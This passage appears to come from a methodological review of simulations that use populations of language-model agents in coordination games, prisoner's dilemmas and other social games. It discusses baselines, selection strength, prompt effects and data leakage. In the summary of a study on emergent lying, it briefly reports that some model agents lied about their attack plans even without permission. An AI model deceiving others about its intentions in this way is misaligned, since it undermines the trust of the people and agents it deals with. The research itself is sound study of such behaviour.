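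The same example shows when agreement can last. Suppose everyone says B, and one agent says A by mistake. That A stays in one listener's memory for three interactions, with a 20% chance of leading to another A each time, so it leads to 0.6 more As on average. Because this is less than one, the mistake dies out and agreement on B is stable. If the chance were 40%, each A would lead to 1.2 more on average, and A would spread.

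Flint and colleagues made this calculation for the full model, using the largest eigenvalue to measure how fast small deviations from complete agreement grow or shrink. If it is negative, all small deviations shrink and the agreement is stable, but if it is positive, some grow.

According to the values in the preprint, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4, so the winner depended on the basins of attraction. With Llama 3.1, six of the pairs had only one word on which agreement was stable. For "straight" and "gay", that word was "gay", which helps explain why large Llama 3.1 populations settled on it despite the agents' first preference for "straight". For "less" and "more", agreement was stable on neither word, and large Llama 3.1 populations remained mixed.

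Ashery and colleagues had already seen similar behaviour in direct model runs. They filled every Llama 3.1 agent's memory with Q, and the population switched to M on its own. Llama 3 populations stayed with Q, but a single agent that always said M converted the other 47. Converting a population from M to Q took six agents that always said Q. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it took five such committed agents out of 24 in either direction, which fits its weaker bias.

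### Changing one part of the policy

A stored policy also allows experiments that are impossible with the model itself, because a researcher can change some of the probabilities and keep the rest. To test whether the first choice matters, the researcher could set the probability for the empty memory to 50% and run the population again. To remove the model's preference for a word but keep its tendency to follow others, the researcher could average the probabilities for each memory and its mirror image, in which the two words are swapped. After two mismatches, for example, Llama 3.1 returned to the word it had played first 84.8% of the time if that word was M and 45.1% if it was Q. The averaged policy would use 65% for both. If one word still won more than half of the runs from an even start, the cause would have to be chance or an error in the program.

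Studying the effect of payoffs requires new measurements, because the points are included in the model's prompt. A researcher could measure a second policy with the points left out of the memory, or with more points for matching on A than on B. Comparing populations that follow the two policies would show how much the model's response to payoffs affects the outcome.

In an evolutionary simulation, the copying rule would be a separate part of the program, so the researcher could run the same stored policy thousands of times with payoff-dependent copying and thousands of times with a neutral control. These runs would greatly reduce the uncertainty from chance, but they would not account for rewriting bias, because a fixed policy describes only how agents act.

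### Larger memories, more choices and different agents

The number of possible memories grows quickly with the number of words and the length of the memory. With two words and a memory of ten interactions instead of five, there are about 1.4 million. With ten words and a memory of five, as in part of the study by Ashery and colleagues, there are about 10 billion. In the donor game, agents read strategies written in ordinary language, so a researcher can't list and measure every possible input. Ashery and colleagues note that a population doesn't pass through every possible memory, so a researcher could limit the measurements to those that appear in trial runs. But a change in the game or the starting conditions could produce memories that nobody has measured.

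The method also needs fewer model calls when the developer gives access to the model's output probabilities. Without them, a researcher has to estimate each probability from repeated answers. Collecting 100 answers for each of the 1,365 memories would take 136,500 calls and still leave a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, which matters when a population can amplify a small preference.

Prediction is also harder for models that reason before they answer. Flint and colleagues had the models answer first and give their reasons afterwards, so that the choice depended only on the prompt. If a model reasons first, its choice also depends on the reasoning, which can differ each time, so reading the scores once is not enough. The policy measured when a model answers immediately may not predict well how the same model chooses with reasoning turned on.

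All agents in these populations ran on the same model and could meet any other agent. A mixed population would need a separate policy for each model and equations that track each model's agents separately. A network would need equations that account for who meets whom. Network structure can change the result. Passaro and colleagues found that the winning pronoun depended on how the agents were connected.

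A policy is specific to one task and one prompt. Flint and colleagues found similar patterns when they varied the temperature, memory length and payoffs. They also tested agents that gave short reasons for their choices, which other agents could read. Populations of these agents still developed new biases that grew with group size, but the researchers say that reversal needs more testing in this setting.

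## What would simple payoff-driven agents do in the same game?

A stored policy keeps the language model's choices and runs everything else in ordinary code. A researcher can also leave the model out and calculate what agents with simple, known rules would do in the same game. A matched baseline uses the same payoffs and population size as the language-model run, but its agents change strategy mainly by copying others, favoring those that earn more. It shows what selection and drift would produce without any model default or rewriting bias.

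### The Fermi rule

The usual copying rule in such baselines is the formula that Willis and colleagues used for their 512 users, which researchers call the Fermi rule. If a scale λ multiplies every payoff in the game, the probability of copying a peer becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·λ·d)),

where β is again the intensity of selection and d is the payoff difference at λ = 1.

If d = 2 and β = 0.1, the probability is 0.55 at λ = 1 and 0.88 at λ = 10. Keeping λ at 1 and raising β to 1 also gives 0.88, because the probability depends on λ and β only through their product. Multiplying all payoffs by ten therefore has the same effect as making selection ten times as intense.

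### From one copy to the long run

Suppose that everyone in a population of N agents plays strategy B, and one agent switches to A. When m agents play A, write T⁺(m) for the probability that their number rises by one in the next step, and T⁻(m) for the probability that it falls by one. The probability that A takes over is

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ [T⁻(1)/T⁺(1) × … × T⁻(k)/T⁺(k)]),

where k runs from 1 to N − 1.

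The number rises when an agent playing B compares itself with one playing A and copies it, and falls in the opposite case. The two kinds of comparison are equally likely, so under the Fermi rule each ratio T⁻/T⁺ equals e^(−β·λ·d), where d is A's payoff advantage at that point. If A has no advantage, every ratio is 1 and ρ = 1/N, as under neutral copying. If the advantage is constant, the formula becomes

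ρ = (1 − e^(−β·λ·d)) / (1 − e^(−N·β·λ·d)).

To get a long-run prediction from fixation probabilities, researchers often assume that new strategies appear very rarely, which is called the rare-mutation limit. Each new strategy then either takes over or dies out before the next appears, so the population nearly always plays a single strategy. With two strategies, the ratio of time spent on A to time spent on B is ρ for a lone A divided by ρ for a lone B. With a constant advantage, that ratio is e^((N − 1)·β·λ·d). With more strategies, the fixation probabilities give the chances of moving from each strategy to each other one, and the researcher uses these to solve for the long-run share of time spent on each.

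The table shows the results for 100 agents with β = 0.1 and a constant advantage of 2 for strategy A.

| Payoff scale λ | Chance of copying a better-paid peer | Chance that a lone A takes over | Long-run share of time on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.05% | 1.1% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 2.3% | 88% |
| 1 | 55% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 88% | 86% | over 99.9% |

At λ = 0.1, each copying decision is almost a coin flip, yet A dominates 88% of the time because its small advantage applies at every step. With 12 agents instead of 100, A would dominate only 55% of the time. A baseline with the wrong population size can therefore be very inaccurate even if the payoffs and the copying rule are right.

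The rare-mutation limit also describes a much longer run than most language-model simulations. Suppose a new A appears once in every 1,000 copying decisions, which is ten generations for 100 agents. At λ = 1, A would have to appear about 5.5 times before it took over, which would take about 55 generations. Vallinder and Hughes's donor game ran for ten generations. New variants weren't rare there either, since the model wrote a new strategy for every newcomer. For a simulation like that, running simple agents for the same number of generations would be better than using the long-run formula.

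### Five models at ten payoff scales

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *More at Stake*, calculated such a baseline for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and compared it with the play of five language models. The game uses penalties, so lower numbers are better. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. A player that defects alone gets 0 and its partner gets 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten values of λ, from 0.01 to 1,000.

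Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is best, so a perfectly rational player would ignore the scale. The replicator equation, which leaves out chance, also gives the same final state at every scale, and the scale changes only how fast the population gets there. But in a finite population where agents copy each other by the Fermi rule, the scale should matter a great deal.

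The baseline has 100 agents, β = 0.1 and four strategies:

- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
- Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.
- Win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates first, and afterwards only if both players made the same move in the last round.

Each agent also has a 5% chance per round of doing the opposite of what its strategy requires. At λ = 1, a lone defector among agents that always cooperate earns about 2 more per round than they do, as in the table above, and its advantage grows as defectors spread.

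The models played 10,000 games in five languages, always against copies of themselves, with instructions to be either cooperative or selfish. Huynh and colleagues labelled each agent's ten moves with the strategy they most resembled. If no strategy fitted exactly, or several did, they used a small neural network to pick the label. The table gives the percentage of agents labelled "always defect".

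| | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27% | 38% | 61% | 97% | 100% |
| Five models together | 44% | 40% | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 43% | 41% | 45% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 46% | 34% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13% | 25% | 4% | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B | 49% | 50% | 55% | 50% | 52% |
| Grok 4.20 | 67% | 46% | 11% | 8% | 9% |
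| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (not in the total) | 25% | 26% | 30% | 37% | 36% |

In the baseline, higher stakes lead to more defection. In the five language models taken together, they lead to less, but averaging hides how much the models differ. GPT and Grok account for most of the decrease, Claude and Qwen hardly responded, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed no clear trend. Huynh and colleagues reported Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite separately because its developer had marked the version as provisional. It defected more as stakes rose, as the baseline agents did, but the increase was much smaller.

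A shorter version of the study, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, also found that the share of agents resembling "always defect" roughly halved between λ = 0.1 and λ = 10.

The strategy labels are approximate. About 95% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97% of the win-stay-lose-shift labels went to agents whose moves fitted none of the four strategies exactly. The "always defect" labels are more reliable, but 64% of them also went to inexact matches. But a simpler measure supports the overall direction. The share of agents that never cooperated fell from 21.3% at the smallest scale to 8.9% at the largest.

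### How robust is the baseline?

Huynh and colleagues repeated the calculation for 80 combinations of population size, intensity (β) and error rate. In every one, the share of "always defect" was higher at the largest payoff scale than at the smallest. The 80 combinations contain only 16 different curves, from four population sizes and four error rates, because changing β only shifts a curve along the payoff axis. None of these curves falls as the models' combined share did.

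The only exceptions to a steady rise came from agents that made no errors. Without errors, stronger selection at first favours tit-for-tat, which loses only the opening round to a defector and does well against other cooperators. Defection takes over only at higher intensities. With errors, retaliation repeatedly breaks down and defectors benefit at much lower intensities.

At λ = 100 and above, the calculation can also give the wrong long-run winner without warning, because the fixation probabilities become so extreme that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to exactly 0 or 1. Huynh and colleagues avoided this by calculating with 200 digits.

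### Different languages, different directions

The baseline doesn't include prompt language, which affected both how much the models cooperated and how they responded to the stakes. The table shows how often agents cooperated at the smallest and largest scales.

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% → 46% | 65% → 40% | 17% → 23% | 53% → 56% | 35% → 36% |
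| GPT-5.4 Nano | 45% → 76% | 75% → 74% | 49% → 63% | 24% → 65% | 25% → 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94% → 60% | 91% → 61% | 72% → 73% | 69% → 73% | 70% → 74% |
| Qwen3 235B | 47% → 46% | 41% → 33% | 52% → 42% | 48% → 47% | 50% → 38% |
| Grok 4.20 | 14% → 100% | 46% → 100% | 26% → 98% | 39% → 66% | 12% → 69% |

Claude became less cooperative in French, as the baseline predicts, but somewhat more cooperative in English. Gemini became much less cooperative in English and French and changed little in the other languages. Each percentage comes from only 40 games, so the small differences may be due to chance.

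Differences between languages may come from the wording of the prompts rather than the languages themselves. The Arabic and Chinese prompts presented the numbers as penalties but told agents to maximise their reward. This wording was the same at every scale, so it can't by itself explain why a model's cooperation changed with the stakes, though it may have affected how strongly the model responded.

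### Fixed agents and evolving ones

The gap between the models and the baseline shows how the models' defaults, under these prompts, differ from the strategies that selection would favour. It can't show that selection works differently in language-model populations, because no agent in these games copied another or left descendants. Huynh and colleagues also treat the comparison as descriptive.

Part of the response appeared in the first round, when agents had seen only the payoffs and instructions. Across the ten scales, the first-round cooperation rate varied by 76 percentage points for Grok and 18 for Claude. The numbers in the prompt must have directly caused at least some of the change.

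Raising the payoffs to strengthen selection in an evolutionary simulation also affects the model's default behaviour if agents can see the payoffs. With Grok, for example, higher payoffs would make selection favour defection more strongly while making the model itself more cooperative. It is safer to leave the prompt unchanged and change β in the program that handles copying, as Willis and colleagues did.

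### A fitted intensity can hide a model default

A baseline makes a definite prediction only if β, the strength of selection, is known. With 5% errors, the baseline's share of "always defect" rises from 25% without selection to almost 100% under very strong selection. A researcher who can choose β after seeing the results can therefore make the baseline match any share in between.

At λ = 1, 41% of Claude's agents resembled "always defect", compared with 61% in the baseline. Lowering the baseline's selection strength β from 0.1 to about 0.015 would remove the gap. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that Claude's agents copy successful peers under weak selection, when in fact they copied no one.

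Testing a second scale would expose the mistake. With β = 0.015, the baseline predicts nearly 100% defectors at λ = 1,000, but the share with Claude was 45%. Fitting that result would require a β about 600 times smaller. A copying rule has one β at all scales, so needing a different value at each scale suggests that something other than payoffs produced the result.

Units can cause a similar error. Huynh and colleagues used the average payoff per round. If they had used the ten-round total with the same β, every payoff difference would have been ten times larger, and the baseline at λ = 1 would have predicted 97% defectors instead of 61%. Different values of β can also describe equally strong selection. Willis and colleagues used β = 1 with payoffs between 0 and 1, while the baseline here uses β = 0.1 with payoffs that can differ by up to 10 per round at λ = 1. In both, the largest possible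 payoff difference leads to copying 73% of the time.

If a program handles the copying, the researcher can use its β directly. If the language model decides whom to copy, the researcher has to measure β from individual decisions, for example by running the experiment with invented payoffs described earlier and fitting

log-odds of copying = a + β × payoff difference.

The Fermi rule assumes that a = 0. A model that copies an equally successful peer 70% of the time, instead of half the time, has a = 0.85, meaning that it has a tendency to copy that doesn't depend on payoff. Measuring β this way before looking at the population's outcome prevents β from being adjusted afterwards to fit that outcome.

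### Rule-based twins of richer simulations

Many simulations are too complicated to analyze with a formula. In those cases, researchers can replace the language-model agents with simple payoff-driven ones and run both versions in the same environment.

Gupta and colleagues ran simple payoff-driven agents in their shared fishery. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, and its catch is proportional to its effort and the remaining stock. The fish left after the catch then regrow at a rate of 0.2 in a harsh environment and 0.6 in a rich one. Agents can pay to punish others for overfishing, and the group sets a common limit. A run ends when the stock collapses or an agent starves.

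Both kinds of agent face the same resource equations and growth rates but follow different decision rules. Rule-based agents use the Fermi rule to copy effort, monitoring and preferred catch limits, punish only catches above the limit, and set the group's limit at the median of their preferred limits. Language-model agents read about their peers, judge violations for themselves and vote on limits written as text. The two kinds also start differently, because "altruistic" means a range of numbers for rule-based agents and a sentence such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for language-model agents.

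In the harsh environment, altruistic rule-based groups lasted longest. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, while smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting attitude. But each condition had only ten runs, and the share of altruists had no significant overall effect across models (p = 0.106), although its effect differed significantly between models (p = 0.012).

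In the rich environment, mixed groups of rule-based agents did best because they had more variety for selection to act on. Mixed groups of language-model agents had no consistent advantage. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude and GPT-4o groups usually lasted about 30 rounds regardless of their starting mix. The starting mix strongly affected the rule-based groups, but in the language-model groups the share of altruists explained only 2% of the variation in survival time, compared with 28% for the choice of model.

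Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the language-model version. Groups that could learn from their peers' results but not vote survived for 17.6 rounds on average, hardly longer than groups that could do neither (16.2). Groups that could only vote averaged 27.1 rounds, though just 16.7 with GPT-4o. Learning from successful peers, the main source of selection in the rule-based version, therefore seems to have contributed little to survival on its own. Removing the same parts from the rule-based version would show whether this result comes from the models or the game.

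### When the prompt contains the strategy

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) starts from a mathematical model that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used to show that punishment can sustain cooperation in groups. Its simulation puts eight agents into two groups that share restaurant bills. Each agent orders a budget meal, which counts as cooperation, or a premium meal, which counts as defection because the others help to pay for it.

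The researchers took four strategies from the original model and wrote them into the agents' prompts:

- Cooperator-punishers cooperate and punish defectors.
- Easy-going cooperators cooperate but never punish.
- Reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them, and then always cooperate.
- Moralists cooperate, punish defectors, and also punish agents that fail to punish.

After each meal, agents can switch to a peer's strategy by the Fermi rule. This imitation step replaces Boyd and Richerson's population dynamics because their equations are hard to extend beyond a few strategies. The agents also have personal habits that the original model lacks, such as a morning run that requires a nutritious meal.

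Warnakulasuriya and colleagues report that the agents followed their assigned strategies and that punishment led to cooperation, in line with the mathematical model. This shows that language models can carry out such strategies from a written description, but it is weak evidence of selection. Three of the four strategies always cooperate, and the fourth does so after being punished once. If each group has an active punisher, everyone will soon cooperate even if no one copies a more successful peer, so a neutral control could produce the same result.

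### When the simple agents don't evolve

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studies simple payoff-driven agents and language-model agents under the same game rules. Players build industry and military forces, attack their neighbours and use up a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. The researchers varied the initial amount of shared resources for both kinds of agent.

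The rule-based agents have fixed preferences for production and attack. They don't copy successful players, so comparing them with the language models can't measure selection. The comparison can help identify which fixed preferences would lead to outcomes like the models'. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that the simple agents help interpret the models' behaviour, at least partially.

The two kinds of agent also have different information. The researchers told the language-model agents that green energy would restore the biosphere, although in the game it only slows the damage. In some conditions, these agents could also see their neighbours' resources, announce attacks and check whether others had kept their word. Seeing their neighbours' resources led to more attacks, but the biosphere was also better preserved and more players survived. Some agents lied about their plans even without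 permission.

A difference between the language-model agents and the simple ones could come from the false information, from communication or from the model's defaults. Telling the language-model agents the truth in some runs would separate the effect of the false information from the other two.

### What could explain a gap?

A language-model population may depart from its baseline because of a model default, or because its agents use strategies that the baseline leaves out. In the games that Huynh and colleagues recorded, all the models depended more on their own last move than on their partner's. Grok's probability of cooperating was 69 percentage points higher after it had cooperated than after it had defected, but only 19 points higher after its partner had cooperated. For tit-for-tat, these differences would be 0 and 100 points. An agent that mostly repeats its last move behaves very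 differently from any of the conditional strategies in the baseline. Adding such a strategy to the baseline, or using choices measured from the model, would show how much of the gap comes from the baseline's short list of strategies.

Foresight is another possibility. Agents under the Fermi rule look only at what others have already earned, while a language model can read that the game lasts ten rounds and plan ahead. It may cooperate early to avoid retaliation and defect near the end, when retaliation no longer matters. In the shorter version of the payoff study, defection was more common in the last two rounds. If a model cooperated just as often in a one-round game, where retaliation is impossible, fear of retaliation would be a poor explanation for its cooperation.

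The baseline may also be a poor match. Claude and GPT departed from their nearest strategy in about 21% of rounds, compared with a 5% error rate in the main baseline. With 20% errors, the baseline predicts 94% defectors at λ = 1 instead of 61%, so matching their error rate more closely would widen the gap. The baseline also has no equivalent of the instructions to be cooperative or selfish. Qwen cooperated in 7% of rounds when told to be cooperative and in 80% when told to be selfish, perhaps because it took "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police in the prompt's story about two prisoners. About half of Qwen's agents resembled "always defect" at every scale, which may be largely because half of them received each instruction.

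### Agreement without selection

A close match with the baseline can be just as misleading. At λ = 0.25, 47% of Claude's agents resembled "always defect", compared with 45% in the baseline. At λ = 0.5, the shares were 49% for Qwen and 51% for the baseline. A researcher who tested only these scales might have taken the results as evidence of selection, although no selection took place.

The final population in an evolutionary simulation can match a payoff-driven baseline even if selection had no effect, because the model may already prefer the outcome that payoffs favour. For example, if most agents defect in both the first and last generations, the final population will match a baseline that predicts defection. Comparing whole trajectories from the same starting mix is more informative than comparing final shares, but a rewriting bias could still produce the same trend as the baseline.

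A better test is to vary β, the selection intensity, in the copying program while keeping the prompts and payoffs the same. The baseline then predicts a different outcome for each value of β, including the neutral control at β = 0. A model default that doesn't depend on β can match one of these predictions by coincidence, but not all of them.

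## Could the prompt or a recognised game explain the result?

A neutral control can show that a trend comes from the model's own tendencies, but not what causes them. The prompt may suggest the outcome, for example by calling a strategy "selfish" or telling agents to plan revenge. Or the model may recognise a famous game and act the way published studies describe. For example, a model may write tit-for-tat strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma because its training data included reports that tit-for-tat won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980.

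The prompt and the model's recognition of the game can both shape the first strategies, the moves and the rewriting of strategies, but they can't change a copying rule that runs in ordinary code. A result that depends on them may disappear when the wording or the game changes.

### The dispute over the naming game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, criticised the naming-game experiments of Ashery and colleagues, in which 24 agents came to agree on a name without central coordination. One of their objections is that after a match, the program cuts an agent's list of names down to the one that matched, which makes further matches on that name more likely. They therefore consider it trivial that the model keeps choosing that name.

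Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is data leakage, or testing a model on material that was in its training data. Coordination games have a large literature, and an agent whose model was trained on it may repeat the published result. To test whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that the game would converge on a single outcome. GPT-4.1 answered all three questions correctly but did not use the term "naming game".

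*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) answers that the rule about matches is a standard part of the game. The rule applies to one pair at a time and treats all names alike, so it can't explain why a whole population agrees or why one name keeps winning.

On leakage, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* argues that the models had a different game in mind. Eight models were each asked five times whether they were playing against a single player or a whole population, and every answer was a single player. The best plan with a fixed partner is to keep the first name that matches, but that plan would prevent agreement in a population. Suppose 24 agents meet in 12 pairs and choose between two names at random. About six pairs will match, three on each name on average, and if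 those agents never changed their names, the population could never agree. The populations in the paper's experiments did agree, by round 15 for every model except Llama 2, so the agents must have adapted to the partners they met later.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also point out that a few committed agents could overturn an established name, and that Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned one on their own. Both results would be unlikely if the models were repeating a story in which groups settle on a convention and keep it.

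The interviews are weak evidence on both sides. A model asked whether a setup resembles a known theory may draw a connection that it would not make while playing. A model that says there is only one opponent may just be repeating the prompt, which mentions only "Player 2". And a model could apply the general lesson "repeat what worked" without thinking about populations. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that agents may do this and see no problem with it, because they call a convention emergent if it arises from local interactions without a central authority, wherever the agents' habits come from. Barrie and Törnberg want evidence that models organise themselves as people do, rather than evidence that they can reproduce descriptions of people. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "emergent" means.

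Leakage is a plausible explanation for why the populations agreed, but a poor one for why M beat Q in all 40 Llama 3 runs, since the literature on coordination games doesn't favour either letter. It is a more serious concern when published results show which behaviour to expect. Flint Ashery and colleagues acknowledge this for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices. The prisoner's dilemma has the same problem, because many studies report which strategies do well in it.

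The 14 models differ in how well they describe the game, so a better test would check whether populations of the models that fail to recognise it also fail to agree. Even then, the weaker models might fail to agree for other reasons, such as misreading their history of past rounds.

### Rewording the prompt and swapping labels

If a result holds when a researcher rewords the prompt, it does not depend on particular words. Small changes of wording can matter a great deal, as they did in Gurkan and colleagues' rewriting chains.

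It is usually better to add wordings than to add runs. Suppose that final donations have a standard deviation of 12 points between wordings and 10 points between runs with the same wording. With five wordings and ten runs of each, the standard error of the average is

√(12²/5 + 10²/50) ≈ 5.5 points.

Doubling the runs per wording hardly changes this, but using ten wordings with five runs each would reduce it to about 4 points with the same total number of runs.

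Models may also favour an option because of its label or its place in a list. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) scaled the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in English and Vietnamese in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. They used the neutral labels "Option A" and "Option B" but always gave defection the label A, so a preference for the letter A would look like a preference for defection.

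Swapping the labels separates the agents' tendency to defect from the label's influence. If agents defect 60% of the time when defection is labelled A and 44% when it is labelled B, their defection rate without the label's influence is about 52%, and the label shifts it by 8 points in either direction. To separate the effect of the letter from that of its position in the list, a researcher needs four versions of the prompt, with defection under each letter in each position.

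Neither rewording nor swapping labels rules out recognition, because every version still describes the same game.

### Disguising the game

A disguise gives the game a new story, such as the trade negotiation Zúñiga Bolívar used. In runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, noise and a mostly Aggressive starting population, selection went against aggression when the game was described plainly but favoured it when the game was disguised.

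It is unclear why the disguise had this effect. The model may have stopped recognising the game, or the story may have prompted behaviour associated with its setting, such as hard bargaining. The difference may also be due to chance variation in the strategies the model wrote.

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguises work, because a model could still recognise the structure of a game even if, for example, researchers replaced the names with unusual characters. They suggest inventing a completely new game, but researchers would also need to be able to learn something interesting about human behaviour from it, and they would have no earlier results to compare with. An easier precaution is to show the disguised game to the model in a separate conversation and ask what it resembles. If the model names the original game, the disguise has failed, but even a model that doesn't name it may still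 respond to the familiar structure.

### Reversing the payoffs and hiding the rule

A researcher can also change the payoffs so that the published result no longer applies. The prisoner's dilemma described earlier gives each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If both players instead get 2 when only one of them defects, cooperating earns more against both a cooperator (3 instead of 2) and a defector (2 instead of 1). If defection still spreads reliably under these payoffs, selection cannot be the reason.

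If cooperation spreads, the result is harder to interpret, because agents that read the new payoffs may cooperate more from the start, without any selection. The control is therefore most informative when the prompt omits the payoffs that determine which agents are copied.

The market simulation by Pilgrim and colleagues meets this condition. Its agents never learned the market's rules, and both of its markets used the same starting prompt and rewriting instruction. A suggestive prompt or a recognised game could have shifted accuracy in the same direction in both markets, but neither can explain why accuracy rose in one and fell in the other.

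Hiding the selection rule is harder if agents need a goal to play. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, agents read that the best-performing half will survive. To measure the effect of this sentence, a researcher could run the game with and without it, both with real selection and with random survivors. If donations with random survivors ended at 50% with the sentence and 62% without it, then mentioning competition would by itself lower donations by 12 percentage points.

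### Changing the model's default

Another approach is to deliberately change the default and see whether the outcome changes with it. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) did this with political debates. A language model wrote life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents. In each debate, one agent from each party discussed gun violence, racism, climate change or illegal immigration with a third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American". The agents regularly rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, and each debate setup was repeated 40 times.

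The third agent, which represented the model's default, hardly changed its position, while the other two moved towards it. They moved in the same direction when the third agent was absent, so its arguments alone don't explain the shift.

To test whether the default caused this, Taubenfeld and colleagues had Mistral 7B answer 100 questions 20 times each as an agent with a partisan life story. They then fine-tuned the model on these 2,000 answers. The table shows the results of fine-tuning towards Republican views. The attitude score is the third agent's final rating of racism as a problem, and MMLU is a general knowledge test.

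| Version of Mistral 7B | Attitude score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.4 | 59.0% |
| Fine-tuned, fewest trainable weights | 5.1 | 57.6% |
| Fine-tuned, more weights | 4.3 | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuned, still more weights | 2.5 | 54.3% |
| Fine-tuned, most weights | 1.9 | 48.6% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained to prefer Republican answers over Democratic ones | 0.4 | 57.0% |

Taubenfeld and colleagues then repeated the debates with the original life stories. All three agents rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Fine-tuning towards Democratic views had the opposite effect, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the shift.

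This is good evidence that the default influenced the debates, but the training answers came from an agent playing a partisan, so the training may also have changed how the model plays such roles. The debates had at most three agents and no copying or selection. Brockers and colleagues later fine-tuned Mixtral on text that did not come from the model, and the agents' opinions again moved with the training, but their study had no selection either.

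In an evolutionary simulation, a researcher would need to change the model's default behaviour and compare runs with and without selection. Suppose donations without selection end at 60% with the original model and 30% with a version trained to be stingy. If they end at 70% and 64% with selection, the 30-point change in the default has shifted the outcome by only 6 points, so selection has largely overridden the default. If they end at 70% and 40%, the outcome has shifted by the full 30 points, and selection has added 10 points with each model.

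Any fine-tuning can change a model in unintended ways, so the comparison should include a version trained on the same amount of unrelated text. Researchers can instead use steering, which doesn't require retraining. It adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs, and the researcher can adjust the pattern's strength.

The same method could test recognition. A researcher could fine-tune a model on invented articles that report, for example, that unconditional defection always wins the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If agents then defected more with the same payoffs and prompt, that would be evidence that published findings can influence their play, but it would not show how much the real literature has done so.

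Familiarity with a game can also distort comparisons between models. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) address a similar problem in ordinary ability tests, where some models have had more practice than others. They fine-tune all models on the same task data before comparing them, and claimed cases of emergent ability largely disappear. Giving models equal practice before a simulation could show whether one model's populations cooperate more because it knows the game better. But the practice material would have to avoid favouring any strategy, or it would give the models a new default.

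### When the prompt contains the moral type

Ziheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated a prehistoric society to study how morality evolved. Eight agents, running on GPT-5 mini, gather plants, hunt, talk, share, rob, fight and reproduce for up to 80 steps. They die when they run out of health points or reach the maximum age. Each agent's prompt assigns it one of four moral types:

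- Universal agents care about everyone and never rob or fight.
- Reciprocal agents care about those who care about others in return.
- Kin-focused agents care only about relatives.
- Selfish agents try to live long and have many children, but don't help those children.

Each run starts with two agents of each type, and children inherit their parent's type exactly. In the baseline, food is plentiful, agents can see each other's types, and they have two rounds for talking and sharing before they hunt or gather. Each of the other settings changes one of these conditions. The table shows how many runs ended with at least one agent of each type alive.

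| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talking and sharing | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The table only partly supports Ziheng and colleagues' conclusion that cooperation drives survival and that selfish agents are strongly disfavoured in every setting. Selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones in the baseline, and more often than kin-focused ones in two other settings. Overall, they survived in 4 of the 20 runs, whereas 8.5 would be expected if the four types had equal chances. Luck alone would produce a count this low at most about 3% of the time. This is moderate evidence that selfish agents are disfavoured overall, but weak evidence about any single setting.

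The result is clearer for kin-focused agents, which survived in 6 of 8 baseline runs but in none of the 8 runs with scarce food or less time to talk (p = 0.007 by Fisher's exact test, although this comparison was not planned in advance). Their moral description was the same in every run, so its wording alone cannot have determined whether they survived.

The study's robustness checks mostly test whether agents act according to their assigned types. GPT-5 inferred the agents' types from records of their behaviour and was right 89% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 87% and 86% with two rewordings of the prompts, 78% without the agents' memory, and 67% without any of the extra modules. These results show that agents do act according to their types and that the modules help them do so. They don't show whether the same types would survive under a different wording,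 because Ziheng and colleagues do not report survival for the reworded prompts or the reduced versions.

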